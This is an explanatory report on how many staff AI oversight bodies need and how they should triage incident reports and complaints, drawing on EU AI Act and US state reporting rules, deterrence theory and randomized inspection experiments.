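# How many staff AI oversight bodies need, and how they should sort incident reports and complaints

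## What AI oversight bodies receive and what they must do with it

An AI oversight body is a public authority that checks whether companies obey the law on artificial intelligence. Some are new, such as the AI Office, the European Commission department that enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models. These models can do many different tasks, and other companies build them into their products. Most oversight bodies are older regulators with an extra task. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) found that four in five of the bodies it mapped had mandates that predate general-purpose AI models.

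AI oversight bodies receive accident reports from companies about their own systems, complaints from the public, and tips from insiders about what they have seen at work. Each of these is a signal, meaning information that may point to a breach of the law or to a danger. Staff have to read each signal, decide whether the body has jurisdiction, find out what happened and, if a company broke the rules, make it stop. With too few staff, a body builds up a backlog of open cases, and companies have less reason to fear being caught. Hiring more staff costs public money, and specialists are scarce. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the pool of evaluators qualified to assess the most advanced models as thin. A body that reads signals in the order they arrive may reach an urgent warning only after several hundred minor complaints. Sorting signals by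 urgency and value is called triage.

Statutes already set some of the work an AI oversight body must do and some of its deadlines. These requirements partly determine how many inspectors and technical specialists it needs and which incident reports and complaints they should handle first.

### Incident reports from companies

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, distinguishes the provider of an AI system, which develops it or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it in its work. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, scores borrowers or controls part of a power grid. When such a system causes a serious incident, the provider must report it to the country's market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act where the incident occurred. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital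 Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the Act's definition of a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights. The last category could include a hiring tool that unlawfully screens out older applicants.

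Article 55 separately requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the most capable models, to report serious incidents to the AI Office. Two American states have similar laws for frontier developers, the companies that train the largest models. California's governor approved *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025, and its duties began on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both laws use the term "critical safety incident".

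| Law | Who reports | Recipient | Usual deadline | Shorter deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | National market surveillance authority, or the AI Office for systems it supervises | 15 days | 10 days for a death; 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk | AI Office | "Without undue delay" | None fixed |
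| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

The EU periods in the first row come from the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 73*. They start when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. A provider may send an incomplete report first and a full one later, so staff may have to read two reports on the same event. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026) gives the Californian deadlines. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, the 24-hour report goes to law enforcement, so the Office of Emergency Services may not be the first to hear of the most serious cases. PolicyRisk,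 a bill tracker, summarises New York's rule as giving developers 72 hours from when they determine, or reasonably believe, that an incident has occurred.

New York asks for only four things in a report: the date, why the event qualifies, whether the event involved the developer's internal use of a model, and a short plain description. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that members of the public may also file these reports. A short form is quick to read, but it leaves most of the fact-finding to the new office.

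### Complaints and insiders' tips

Under Article 85 of the AI Act, any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act may complain to the relevant market surveillance authority. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* points out that complainants need no specific interest or legal standing, so they do not have to show that the breach harmed them. The authority must take complaints "into account for the purpose of conducting market surveillance activities" and handle them under procedures that it sets up itself. The article sets no deadline and does not require the authority to investigate or to report an outcome.

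The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), is far more demanding. A data protection authority must handle every complaint from a person whose data are at stake, investigate it to the extent appropriate and inform the complainant of progress and outcome. A complainant who hears nothing for three months can go to court, and some have. An authority's workload under the GDPR therefore depends largely on how many complaints it receives. Under Article 85 of the AI Act, an authority can treat complaints as intelligence. For example, if it logs a hundred complaints and sees that sixty concern the same product, it can open one case. It still has to read them all, because it must take them into account.

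The AI Office runs a complaint form for the systems it supervises itself. A second channel, under Article 89(2), is for companies that build products on another firm's general-purpose model and believe the model's provider has broken its obligations. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* (2026) reports that complainants must give their names on both routes, and that on the second the Commission keeps personal data for ten years after closing a file. A company complaining about its own supplier has to consider that the supplier may read the file to defend itself. Such complaints may be few and well documented.

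Insiders have a third route, which permits anonymity. Article 87 extends the EU's Whistleblower Directive to reports of AI Act breaches, and insiders who make them have been protected against retaliation since 2 August 2026. The AI Office opened its whistleblower tool in November 2025, which gives insiders a timetable that ordinary complainants lack. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) reports that the Office confirms receipt within seven working days, states within fourteen whether it is competent to handle the report, and gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

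### One complaint, from receipt to feedback

Suppose a user in Portugal believes that a companion chatbot conceals that it is software. Since 2 August 2026, providers must ensure that people know when they are talking to a machine, unless it is obvious. The company that makes this chatbot also trained the model it runs on, so the complaint belongs with the AI Office.

People can complain in any official EU language through the form described in the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, and they receive a reference number. They must name the country and describe the alleged breach in detail. Receiving an incident report creates more compulsory work, because a national authority must immediately notify the Commission of every serious incident, whether or not it has acted.

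*Admissibility.* Staff check whether the Office has jurisdiction. If the maker had licensed its model from another firm, the complaint would normally have gone to a national authority instead. Users often cannot tell who trained a model, so they are likely to send some complaints to the wrong body. The Office has committed to telling people when a matter is outside its remit. It may also pass the complaint to the right authority if the complainant agrees, but it does not have to.

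The authority has the most discretion at first assessment. The law sets no deadline for assessing the Portuguese complaint and no minimum depth of inquiry. For an incident report under Article 73, however, the market surveillance authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving it. A national authority with well-founded reasons to suspect a breach can also ask the AI Office to look into a system that the Office supervises. The Office must then announce within four months that it will use its powers or explain why it will not. It would therefore have to give a reasoned answer if a national authority took up the user's suspicion, though the user has no right to one by complaining directly.

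*Investigation.* The AI Office "may" open an investigation when it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, whereas a national authority "shall" evaluate a system once it has sufficient reason to consider that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. The authority must still judge what counts as sufficient reason. After a serious incident, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault, and the authority then checks the provider's account. This saves the authority work if it employs someone who can tell a sound technical explanation from a poor one.

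The compulsory work grows when a case reaches the stage of a measure or fine. Before finding a breach, the AI Office must send the company its preliminary findings and respect its right to see the file. It must then adopt and publish its decision. If it finds no grounds for a breach decision, it must adopt a decision closing the case. It may shorten the process by making the company's own commitments binding. A national authority that finds a breach must order the company to correct it within 15 working days at most. If the company fails to comply, the authority must restrict or withdraw the system and inform the other member states, which normally have three months to object. The AI Office's power to penalise expires five years after a breach ends, so a long enough backlog can prevent a penalty.

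The whistleblower receives feedback within the promised three to six months, and a national authority whose request led to a case receives periodic updates. The Portuguese user is not guaranteed any feedback under Article 85.

The first assessment is therefore where a short-staffed authority can lawfully save work on complaints. Reading a complaint takes little time, and the authority can choose whether to open a case, but once it opens one, staff must complete a series of steps.

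### The AI Office's powers since August 2026

The AI Office gained its formal powers over providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Under Article 91 the Commission, acting through the Office, may request documents and information. Under Article 92 the Office may evaluate a model itself if the documents are insufficient or if it is investigating a systemic risk. It must first consult the board of member states' representatives. It may request access to the model and its source code, and outside experts may do the testing. Under Article 93 the Commission may request that a provider comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

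Article 101 caps fines at 3 percent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1 percent for withholding information or access, but Osborne Clarke's copy of the text has a single ceiling for all these failures. For AI systems, as opposed to models, the maximum fine for a prohibited practice is 7 percent or €35 million.

None of these powers requires the Office to act on a given signal. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, reports that the Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and may use formal powers if they fail. Dialogue involves less procedure but requires staff who understand the models as well as the developers' engineers do. The procedural rules for cases about AI systems were still in draft in November 2026, when the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation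 on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) called for stronger protection of third parties who supply information.

Industry can pay some of the cost. The AI Office may recover the full cost, including staff, of its work on a breach by an AI system it supervises. New York will charge large developers a proportional levy, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. The levy is a steadier way to fund salaries because it does not depend on winning cases.

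### The later dates for high-risk systems

The AI Act's heaviest requirements do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026), postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems. Those for listed uses, such as hiring and credit, now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, from 2 August 2028. The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attribute the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

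Article 73 has formally applied since August 2026, but the rules that define a high-risk system take effect only with the postponed chapters, so oversight bodies can receive few or no compulsory reports under it before December 2027. Even then, reports will arrive slowly at first, because most systems already on the market fall under the rules only once their design changes significantly. People can already complain about unlabelled deepfakes and prohibited practices, which since 2 December 2026 have included systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent.

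Several countries had no authority to take complaints. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities, yet *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) found only eight of 27 on the Commission's list of national contact points in March 2026. Denmark had still not chosen its authorities in August, because the bill to set up the system had lapsed with an election. In B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), Johan Busse, chair of the country's Data Ethics Council, said that a citizen who spotted an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain. A staffing planner could learn very little from low complaint counts in such countries.

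### Two workloads

The channels bring in two different kinds of work. The first is a large number of mostly small complaints about systems in everyday use. The AI Office alone supervises the AI inside Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok, LinkedIn and Google Search, and anyone with grounds to suspect a breach there may write to it. An authority can estimate this workload by multiplying the number of complaints by the hours a typical case takes. Legally trained case handlers can do most of the work, and a week's delay on one file rarely does much harm.

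The other is a small number of grave incidents at a handful of developers. In January 2026, LawAI could name only two companies publicly known to meet California's definition of a frontier developer, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI counted as a large one. Months may pass without a report from such a small group. When one comes, it may concern a model that millions of people use, and the authority may have only days to judge the developer's explanation. It cannot wait until then to recruit the specialists. The number of developers and models it oversees, and how quickly it must be able to respond, are therefore a better starting point for staffing than average caseload. Dividing two or three reports a year by any normal output per employee would suggest that it needs almost no staff.

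The same office may receive both incident reports and complaints, and a serious fault can first show up as scattered minor complaints. Gomez and colleagues compared the Californian and EU reporting rules and, according to Schwab and colleagues' summary, found no duty to report near misses and no mechanism for adding up related incidents that each fall below the reporting threshold. Companies do not have to point out such patterns, so the authority may miss them unless its own staff look for them.

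## Theory: how rare inspections can deter

An authority with a few dozen staff cannot check most of what companies do with AI, but it may not have to. A company may obey a rule even when an inspection is unlikely, if the fine is large enough. Economists have worked out how low the chance of inspection can be before the fine stops deterring, which gives a first estimate of how many inspections an authority needs.

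### The expected penalty

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that dates from 1968, treated lawbreaking as an ordinary economic choice. People commit an offence if they expect more from it than from other uses of their time and money. For fines, Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, put the condition in one line. An offender breaks the rule only if

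g > p × f

where g is the gain from the breach, p is the detection probability and f is the fine. The product p × f is the expected penalty. Detection probability here means the chance that the authority both finds the breach and proves it.

Under the AI Act, which caps fines for model developers at 3 percent of turnover, a developer with a turnover of €10 billion would face a maximum fine of €300 million. Suppose it can save €50 million, or 0.5 percent of turnover, by skipping a safety evaluation that the law requires. If the detection probability is 1 percent, the expected penalty is €3 million, so the developer gains €47 million on average by skipping the evaluation. To remove that profit, the authority needs a detection probability of 0.5 divided by 3, or about 17 percent.

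Inspecting one company in six is enough only if inspectors find and prove every breach at the companies they visit. If they prove half, they have to visit one company in three. A more skilled team that proved two-thirds could visit one in four. An oversight body with good technical specialists can therefore do fewer inspections.

The annual chance of detection needed to deter a breach also depends on whether the breach saves money once or every year. Skipping an evaluation saves money once, but the authority may be able to discover the breach for years. With a 3.6 percent chance of finding it each year, the authority has about a 17 percent chance of finding it within five years. A developer that saves €50 million every year by leaving safety posts unfilled is harder to deter, because it can weigh each year's saving against that year's risk. The authority needs a 17 percent chance of catching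 that developer each year.

### Why fines cannot replace inspectors

Under the formula, if the legislature doubles the fine, the authority can halve its inspections and the expected penalty stays the same. Becker showed that if offenders care only about the average outcome, the cheapest policy is to push the detection probability towards zero and raise the punishment to match. Polinsky and Shavell reach the same result in their simplest model, where the best fine equals everything the offender owns.

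They also think there is a lot of room to raise actual fines. They cite an estimate that monetary sanctions on corporations equalled, on average, only 33 percent of the harm they had caused. An AI authority that habitually fines well below its legal ceiling could deter more with the same staff by raising its fines. Beyond that point, substituting fines for inspectors stops working, for several reasons that the same two economists give.

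A start-up with €2 million in the bank cannot pay more than that, so a €15 million fine deters it no more than a €2 million fine. The authority has to make up the difference with a higher probability of detection. Polinsky and Shavell (1991), in *A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals*, showed that when offenders differ in wealth, the best fine is generally below the wealth of the richest. Setting fines as a share of turnover helps account for these differences, but a start-up may have valuable technology and almost no turnover.

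Fines also have to be higher for worse offences, so that someone who has committed a lesser one still has a reason to stop there. Economists call this marginal deterrence. A kidnapper who already faces the maximum sentence, for example, has no legal reason to spare the victim. The AI Act sets a single ceiling on fines for model providers. If the AI Office fined every refusal to hand over documents at that ceiling, a company that had already refused would risk no further fine by also hiding a serious fault. The Office therefore has to keep fines for lesser breaches low, and it has to check more often for those fines to deter.

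An authority weakens deterrence both when it clears guilty companies, which lowers the expected fine for breaking the rule, and when it fines innocent ones, which makes obeying the rule less worthwhile. If it wrongly clears 30 percent of the guilty companies it investigates and wrongly fines 5 percent of the innocent ones, the fine deters only 65 percent as much as it would without errors. Deterring the developer in the example would then require a detection probability of 26 percent instead of 17. When fines are large, the risk of a wrongful finding may also lead cautious companies to spend too much on precautions.

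People also object to punishments that are out of proportion to the offence. In Polinsky and Shavell's example of double parking, if the expected penalty should be $10, a city could fine offenders $10,000 and catch one in a thousand. If people consider anything over $100 unfair, the city has to catch one in ten, which is a hundred times as many. It may instead tolerate more double parking, because each extra check deters less when the fine is small.

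They also show how an authority should decide how often to inspect when a single visit can uncover several kinds of breach, from a missing document to a concealed safety failure. It should base the frequency of visits on the most harmful breaches, because the fines for those are already at the maximum. It can lower the fines for the rest.

### The inspection game

The detection probability has been fixed so far, but in practice the authority chooses it and would rather not waste inspectors on companies that obey. An inspection game is a mathematical model of this conflict. In Avenhaus (2004), *Applications of Inspection Games*, the inspector wants to deter illegal activity and, if it happens anyway, to detect it as surely and as early as possible.

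A simple version has one company, one authority and one year. The company can comply, or it can commit a breach that earns €50 million but brings a €300 million fine if the authority inspects. An inspection costs the authority €1 million and always uncovers any breach and stops it before it does harm. An undiscovered breach does €100 million of harm.

If the authority always inspected, the company would always comply, and the authority would be spending €1 million a year for nothing. If it stopped, the company would start breaking the rule and inspections would be worthwhile again. The only stable outcome is for both to be unpredictable. The authority inspects just often enough to leave the company indifferent:

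€50 million = p × €300 million, so p = 1/6

The company breaks the rule just often enough to leave the authority indifferent. With v as the probability of a breach,

€1 million = v × €100 million, so v = 1%

The inspection rate depends only on the company's gain and the fine, not on the size of the harm. If the legislature doubled the fine, the authority would inspect half as often and the company would break the rule as often as before. This is because the breach rate, v, depends on the cost of an inspection and the harm it prevents. Cheaper inspections therefore reduce breaches. If each inspection cost €500,000, the breach rate would fall to 0.5 percent.

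For an authority with 60 such companies, the model gives ten inspections a year. With nine, the expected penalty is €45 million, less than the €50 million gain from breaking the rule, so every company profits by breaking it. An authority that sees very few breaches may conclude that it has too many inspectors, cut their number slightly and lose most of the compliance it had.

The authority can do much better by announcing an inspection strategy and committing to it, which *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls leadership. If companies believe that the authority will inspect slightly more than one in six of them whatever happens, they all comply. The commitment reduces the average combined cost of inspections and undiscovered breaches from €1 million to about €170,000 per company, with practically the same number of inspections.

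The promise to inspect is hard to keep because the authority has to go on inspecting companies it expects to be following the rules. When complaints pile up, managers will want to move inspectors to complaint work. A separate inspection budget or a published minimum number of inspections makes that harder. Companies should also not be able to tell when the year's inspections have run out, because they could then safely break the rules for the rest of the year.

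### Harrington's two groups

If the authority cannot afford to inspect at a rate of one in six, or the fines it can impose are too small, it can use a scheme Winston Harrington proposed in 1988 that takes a company's record into account. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) sets out the scheme with numbers and tests it on students.

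The authority sorts companies into a lenient group and a strict one. In the main example, complying costs a company 200 per period. Companies in the lenient group face a 20 percent chance of inspection each period and a fine of 50 if caught violating the rules, while those in the strict group face a 50 percent chance and a fine of 300. A company caught in the lenient group moves to the strict one. If inspectors later find it complying, it has a 90 percent chance of moving back.

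A company that considered only a single period would not comply, because the expected fine in the strict group is half of 300, or 150, which is less than the 200 it costs to comply. But a company that keeps breaking the rule in the strict group can never leave it. With future costs slightly discounted, the model's formulas give that company a total expected cost of 1,500. A company that complies until it returns to the lenient group, and cheats once it is there, faces a total of about 880. It therefore complies while it is in the strict group in order to get out. Economists call this effect leverage.

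In the long run, about 31 of every 100 companies are in the strict group and complying, and the authority carries out about 29 inspections per period. If it spread those inspections evenly across all companies, none would comply, because the expected fine would be only 87. Polinsky and Shavell mention the simpler alternative of concentrating on some offenders and ignoring the rest, for example by auditing only taxpayers whose surnames begin with certain letters. The table compares these uses of the same budget, with a top fine of 300 throughout.

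| Use of 29 inspections per 100 companies | Complying companies if compliance costs 200 | Complying companies if compliance costs 340 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chance for every company | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed list, each company inspected two times in three | 43 | 0 |
| Harrington's two groups | 31 | 31 |

Harrington's scheme helps most where compliance costs more than the largest fine, because ordinary inspection fails there even if inspectors visit every company every time. The scheme adds little where the fine is well above the gain, as in the example of the developer that could lose €300 million to save €50 million. An AI authority would need it mainly if courts, or the authority's own caution, kept fines far below the ceiling. The authority would also need enough companies to sort, since it can treat all of them strictly if there are only five frontier developers.

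Under this scheme, companies in the lenient group cheat, and the authority has to accept it. Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, found a cheaper version, in which the authority moves companies into the strict group at random and releases them only after an inspection shows compliance. Inspection errors are a danger in any such design. If the authority adds a third group for habitual offenders and never releases them, and inspectors sometimes mistake compliance for a breach, every company eventually ends up in that group.

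Cason and Gangadharan paid 114 undergraduates to play the part of companies. In the strict group, when compliance cost 200 and the chance of release was good, the students broke the rule 37 percent of the time, where the theory predicts never. When the chance of release was only 10 percent, they broke it 49 percent of the time, where the theory predicts always. Violations rose as the incentive to comply weakened, but far more gradually than the theory predicts. Risk aversion did not explain the pattern. A model in which people make mistakes, but fewer when mistakes cost more, fit the data best.

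The participants were students playing for about $13 each, whereas a large developer has lawyers to calculate its risks. Still, the result suggests that compliance changes more gradually around the threshold than the inspection game predicts. If the threshold is ten inspections, an authority that manages nine probably loses only some compliance, and one that manages ten should not expect every company to obey.

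### When companies report themselves

An authority can carry out fewer inspections if companies report their own breaches. Kaplow and Shavell added this possibility to the theory in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). A company will report a breach if the fine it then faces is slightly below the expected penalty for staying silent. Polinsky and Shavell give an example with a $1,000 fine and a 10 percent chance of detection. The expected penalty is $100, so a $99 fine for self-reporting would lead companies to report. Deterrence hardly changes, because breaking the rule still costs about $100 on average.

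The authority no longer has to find these offenders or prove who they are, and the offenders accept a smaller fine instead of risking a larger one. Early reports also help limit damage, as when a factory reports a toxic leak in time to contain it. The savings are smaller where staff have to stay on duty anyway. A police officer watching for speeding cars must remain at the roadside even if some drivers confess. An AI authority that keeps specialists ready for a rare emergency is in a similar position.

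Reduced fines encourage self-reporting only if companies that stay silent risk being caught. With a 17 percent chance of detection, the developer facing a €300 million fine will report itself if the reduced fine is below €50 million. With a 1 percent chance, the reduced fine has to be below €3 million. Breaking the rule then costs almost nothing whether or not the company confesses, so self-reporting cannot make up for a lack of inspectors.

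The same logic applies to compulsory incident reports, because a company still has to decide whether to comply. Reporting may bring an investigation, lawsuits and bad publicity. Suppose these cost €5 million, and the fine for concealing an incident is €150 million. If the incident hurt customers and has a 60 percent chance of coming out anyway, concealment has an expected cost of €90 million and the company reports. If it happened inside the company and has a 2 percent chance of being discovered, the expected cost of concealment is €3 million and the company has a reason to stay quiet. An authority with weak detection will therefore tend to receive reports of incidents it would have heard about anyway, and a low number of reports about internal incidents is poor evidence that few occur.

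### How offenders respond in practice

Companies rarely know the probability of detection, although everything above assumes they do. They are deterred by the probability they believe in. Polinsky and Shavell point out that if offenders take a year to notice that the chance of detection has risen from 10 to 15 percent, the authority pays for a year of extra inspections that add little deterrence. They also note that if people treat every small chance as 1 percent, raising the real figure from 0.5 to 1 percent adds no deterrence.

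A new authority has no track record, so its early cases may shape companies' beliefs about enforcement for years. This gives it a reason to finish a few visible cases quickly. Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that one additional fine against an American water polluter reduced violations across the state in the following year. If companies believe the chance of inspection is 5 percent when it is really 17, the authority may gain more by publishing its results than by hiring.

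The theory also treats the certainty and severity of punishment as interchangeable, although research on crime suggests that certainty deters more. In the theory, a 10 percent chance of a €10 million fine is equivalent to a 1 percent chance of a €100 million fine, because the expected cost of each is €1 million. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), an American government summary of work by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". Tyler (2024) ranks the likelihood of punishment first, speed second and severity last.

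Becker knew of this pattern, and his theory implies that people who respond more to the chance of conviction than to the sentence must like taking risks. Deterring such people at the lowest cost requires a substantial chance of detection rather than an enormous punishment that hardly anyone receives. Most of this evidence concerns individuals who commit crimes, and a listed company with a compliance department may weigh the risks more coolly. But managers make the company's decisions, and they may have left before a fine arrives. If they discount a distant fine as other people do, the evidence favours spending on inspectors and faster cases over raising the maximum fine.

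However, companies often comply more than their expected penalties would predict. *Regulatory Dealing* notes that the US Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursues the violations it sees and that expected penalties are small compared with the cost of compliance, yet firms still comply a significant portion of the time. Harrington devised his two groups to explain this. *Regulatory Dealing* proposes instead that the agency tolerates some breaches in exchange for better compliance elsewhere. Polinsky and Shavell add that social norms play a role, since people feel guilty when they break rules and dislike the disapproval of others. Cason and Gangadharan mention the value of a good public reputation.

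Counting on this surplus would be risky for an AI authority. Nobody knows how uninspected companies behave, so some of the apparent compliance may be undiscovered breaches. According to Polinsky and Shavell, norms work best where others can see the misconduct and the gain from it is small. Neither condition holds when a developer quietly shortens its safety testing to beat a rival to market.

### Harms too large for any fine

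For an offender to bear the full cost of the harm it does, the fine must equal the harm divided by the probability of detection. If an accident does €100 billion of damage and the probability of detection is 10 percent, the fine would have to be €1 trillion, which no company could pay. Once the possible loss exceeds what a company owns, a larger disaster costs its shareholders nothing extra, so the threat of a fine after the event gives them too little reason to take care.

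Polinsky and Shavell discuss the alternative of penalising the dangerous act instead of the harm. In their example, a substandard chemical tank has a 10 percent chance of rupturing and doing $10 million of damage. The owner may be unable to pay $10 million after a rupture, but may well be able to pay $1 million, the expected harm, for using the tank. For AI, the act might be releasing a model without the required tests. Suppose that this creates a one in 10,000 chance of €1 trillion in damage, an expected harm of €100 million. With a maximum fine of €300 million, the authority would need a detection probability of one in three to make the developer's expected fine equal the expected harm. That is twice the probability needed to remove a €50 million saving.

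The calculation depends on the figure of one in 10,000, and nobody can estimate such a figure with confidence. This is a serious weakness of fining companies for the act rather than the damage, because damage is usually easier to measure than risk. For the gravest dangers, the power to restrict or withdraw a model is more useful to an authority than fines. Such orders protect the public even if the company would never have responded to a fine, but they have to come in time. The authority therefore needs people who can recognise a dangerous model before or soon after its release, and the expected-penalty formula can't be used to work out how many.

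### From a detection probability to a number of staff

For ordinary breaches, an authority can use the theory to calculate how many inspections it needs each year. It multiplies the number of companies it supervises by the required probability of detection, then divides by the share of breaches that an inspection finds and proves. With 60 companies, a required probability of one in six and inspectors who find and prove half of the breaches, it needs 20 inspections a year. If each inspection takes one person half a year, that is the equivalent of 10 full-time staff.

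The number of staff needed depends heavily on the inputs. If a breach is worth 0.1 percent of turnover instead of 0.5, the authority needs 2 full-time equivalents. If it is worth 1 percent, it needs 20. Companies know this figure far better than the authority does, and it changes with competition between developers. The success rate of inspections is just as uncertain while methods for testing models are still developing. Shimshack and Ward (2019) used data on American water pollution to compare frequent and infrequent violators. They did not assume that their results would hold elsewhere, and built a framework into which other agencies can put their own figures. An AI authority could use such a framework after a few years of inspections, but it will not have the figures when it hires its first inspectors.

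The authority should not aim to deter every breach. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, it should add staff only until the next euro spent on enforcement prevents a euro of net harm. That point comes before the expected penalty equals the full harm, so some companies will still find it profitable to break the rules. To deter these companies too, a legislature would have to fund inspections that cost more than the harm they prevent.

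Complaints and tips also reduce the number of inspections needed, because they expose breaches without an inspection. Suppose they helped the authority expose and prove a tenth of all breaches. Inspections would then need to supply a detection probability of only 7.4 percent to reach the same total of one in six, so the authority could manage with 9 inspections a year instead of 20. That would free about five and a half full-time equivalents. If reading and following up the complaints and tips takes fewer people than that, the authority saves staff, in addition to preventing harm by acting early on urgent reports.

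## Field experiments: what more inspections achieve

Deterrence theory assumes that companies comply more when an inspection becomes more likely. This is hard to test because regulators send inspectors where they expect trouble. Inspected workplaces therefore often have more injuries than uninspected ones, even though the inspections did not cause the injuries. Inspections may also get credit for improvements that would have happened anyway, because they tend to follow serious accidents, and injury rates usually fall after a very bad year. An agency avoids both problems if it chooses at random which firms to inspect, because the inspected and uninspected firms then differ only by chance before the inspections. Agencies in California, Norway, India and Denmark have done this.

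### What one visit achieves

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace-safety agency randomly selected some firms in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms that were not inspected. Injuries at the inspected firms fell by 9.4 percent relative to the others (95 percent confidence interval 2.1 to 17.7 percent), and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent (8.3 to 51.3 percent). The inspections had no detectable effect on employment, sales or the firms' survival.

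The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims instead of the firms' injury logs. Inspectors often find gaps in those logs and order firms to keep better ones, so recorded injuries can rise after a visit even if the workplace has become safer. An AI authority will have the same problem with incident reports. A company that starts reporting properly after an inspection will look more dangerous, so the authority should not judge its inspections by whether reports fall.

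Levine (2012) told Congress that the decline in injuries lasted at least five years. He valued one inspection very roughly at $230,000 in avoided medical costs and lost earnings. His estimate uses the 26 percent figure, and the same method gives about $70,000 and $450,000 at the two ends of that figure's confidence interval. If an AI inspection takes one specialist half a year, as in the earlier staffing example, a benefit of $70,000 might barely cover the specialist's salary for that time.

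Levine described the study as a randomised trial, but the US Department of Labor reviewed it and rated the evidence only "moderate". The inspecting agency had picked firms by lot, but the researchers did not have the list it drew from, so they had to choose the comparison firms themselves, matching them by industry, region and size. Injury trends in the two groups were similar before the inspections, which makes a serious bias less likely. The same three researchers later ran a full lottery with the federal safety agency, described in Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*.

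The Norwegian environmental agency's position in 2007 was closer to that of a new AI authority. It was starting to enforce rules it had hardly enforced before, on hazardous substances in imported goods such as toys and electronics. It had a list of about 2,000 importers and little idea which of them broke the rules. Each year it could visit about 50 firms and send a self-audit form to between 100 and 200. It therefore assigned the audits at random within groups of firms of similar type and size, and drew many of the audited firms again the following year.

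Telle (2012), in *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations*, analysed the resulting 534 audits. The agency found violations at 41 percent of firms that had not been audited the year before and at 26 percent of those that had. The standard error of this 15-point difference is 4 points, so the true effect probably lies between 7 and 23 points. A visit reduced later violations by 28 percentage points and a self-audit form by 12. A form costs an authority much less than a visit, so a 12-point reduction is good value. However, Telle doubts that discovering a violation changes a firm's behaviour unless the firm expects a penalty for continuing.

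### Why extra inspections did little in Gujarat

The state regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, can close plants that exceed legal pollution limits, but it had too few inspectors to visit every plant as often as the rules prescribed. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with the regulator to test the effect of more inspections. They randomly assigned half of 960 plants to receive extra inspections. Under the design in J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, each of these plants would receive a visit in the first quarter of the year and have a 66 percent chance of another in each later quarter, or about three visits a year. These plants received more than twice as many inspections as the others.

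Plants that received extra inspections complied only slightly more. Duflo and colleagues' *Supplement to “The Value of Regulatory Discretion”* (2018) gives figures for plants that were not sent a reminder letter, which was a separate part of the experiment. Among these plants, 59.5 percent of pollution readings were within the limit without the extra inspections and about 62 percent with them. The standard error of the difference is 2.4 percentage points, so chance could easily explain it. Average pollution hardly changed.

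The extra inspections did little because they were assigned by lottery, without regard to how much each plant was likely to pollute. Officials had a rough idea of which plants polluted most and concentrated their own visits on those. The researchers estimated that half of the plants received less than one of these visits a year, while the plants that officials expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. Many of the extra inspections therefore went to plants that officials had been leaving alone, where inspectors found fewer extreme polluters than on the visits officials chose themselves.

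Officials seldom acted on milder breaches. They took no further action about 80 percent of the time when inspectors measured pollution at up to twice the legal limit, and about 70 percent of the time when it was above five times the limit. The officials did not know which plants were in the experiment, so they treated the new inspection reports like any others. A plant manager who hears nothing more after an inspection has little reason to pay for filters.

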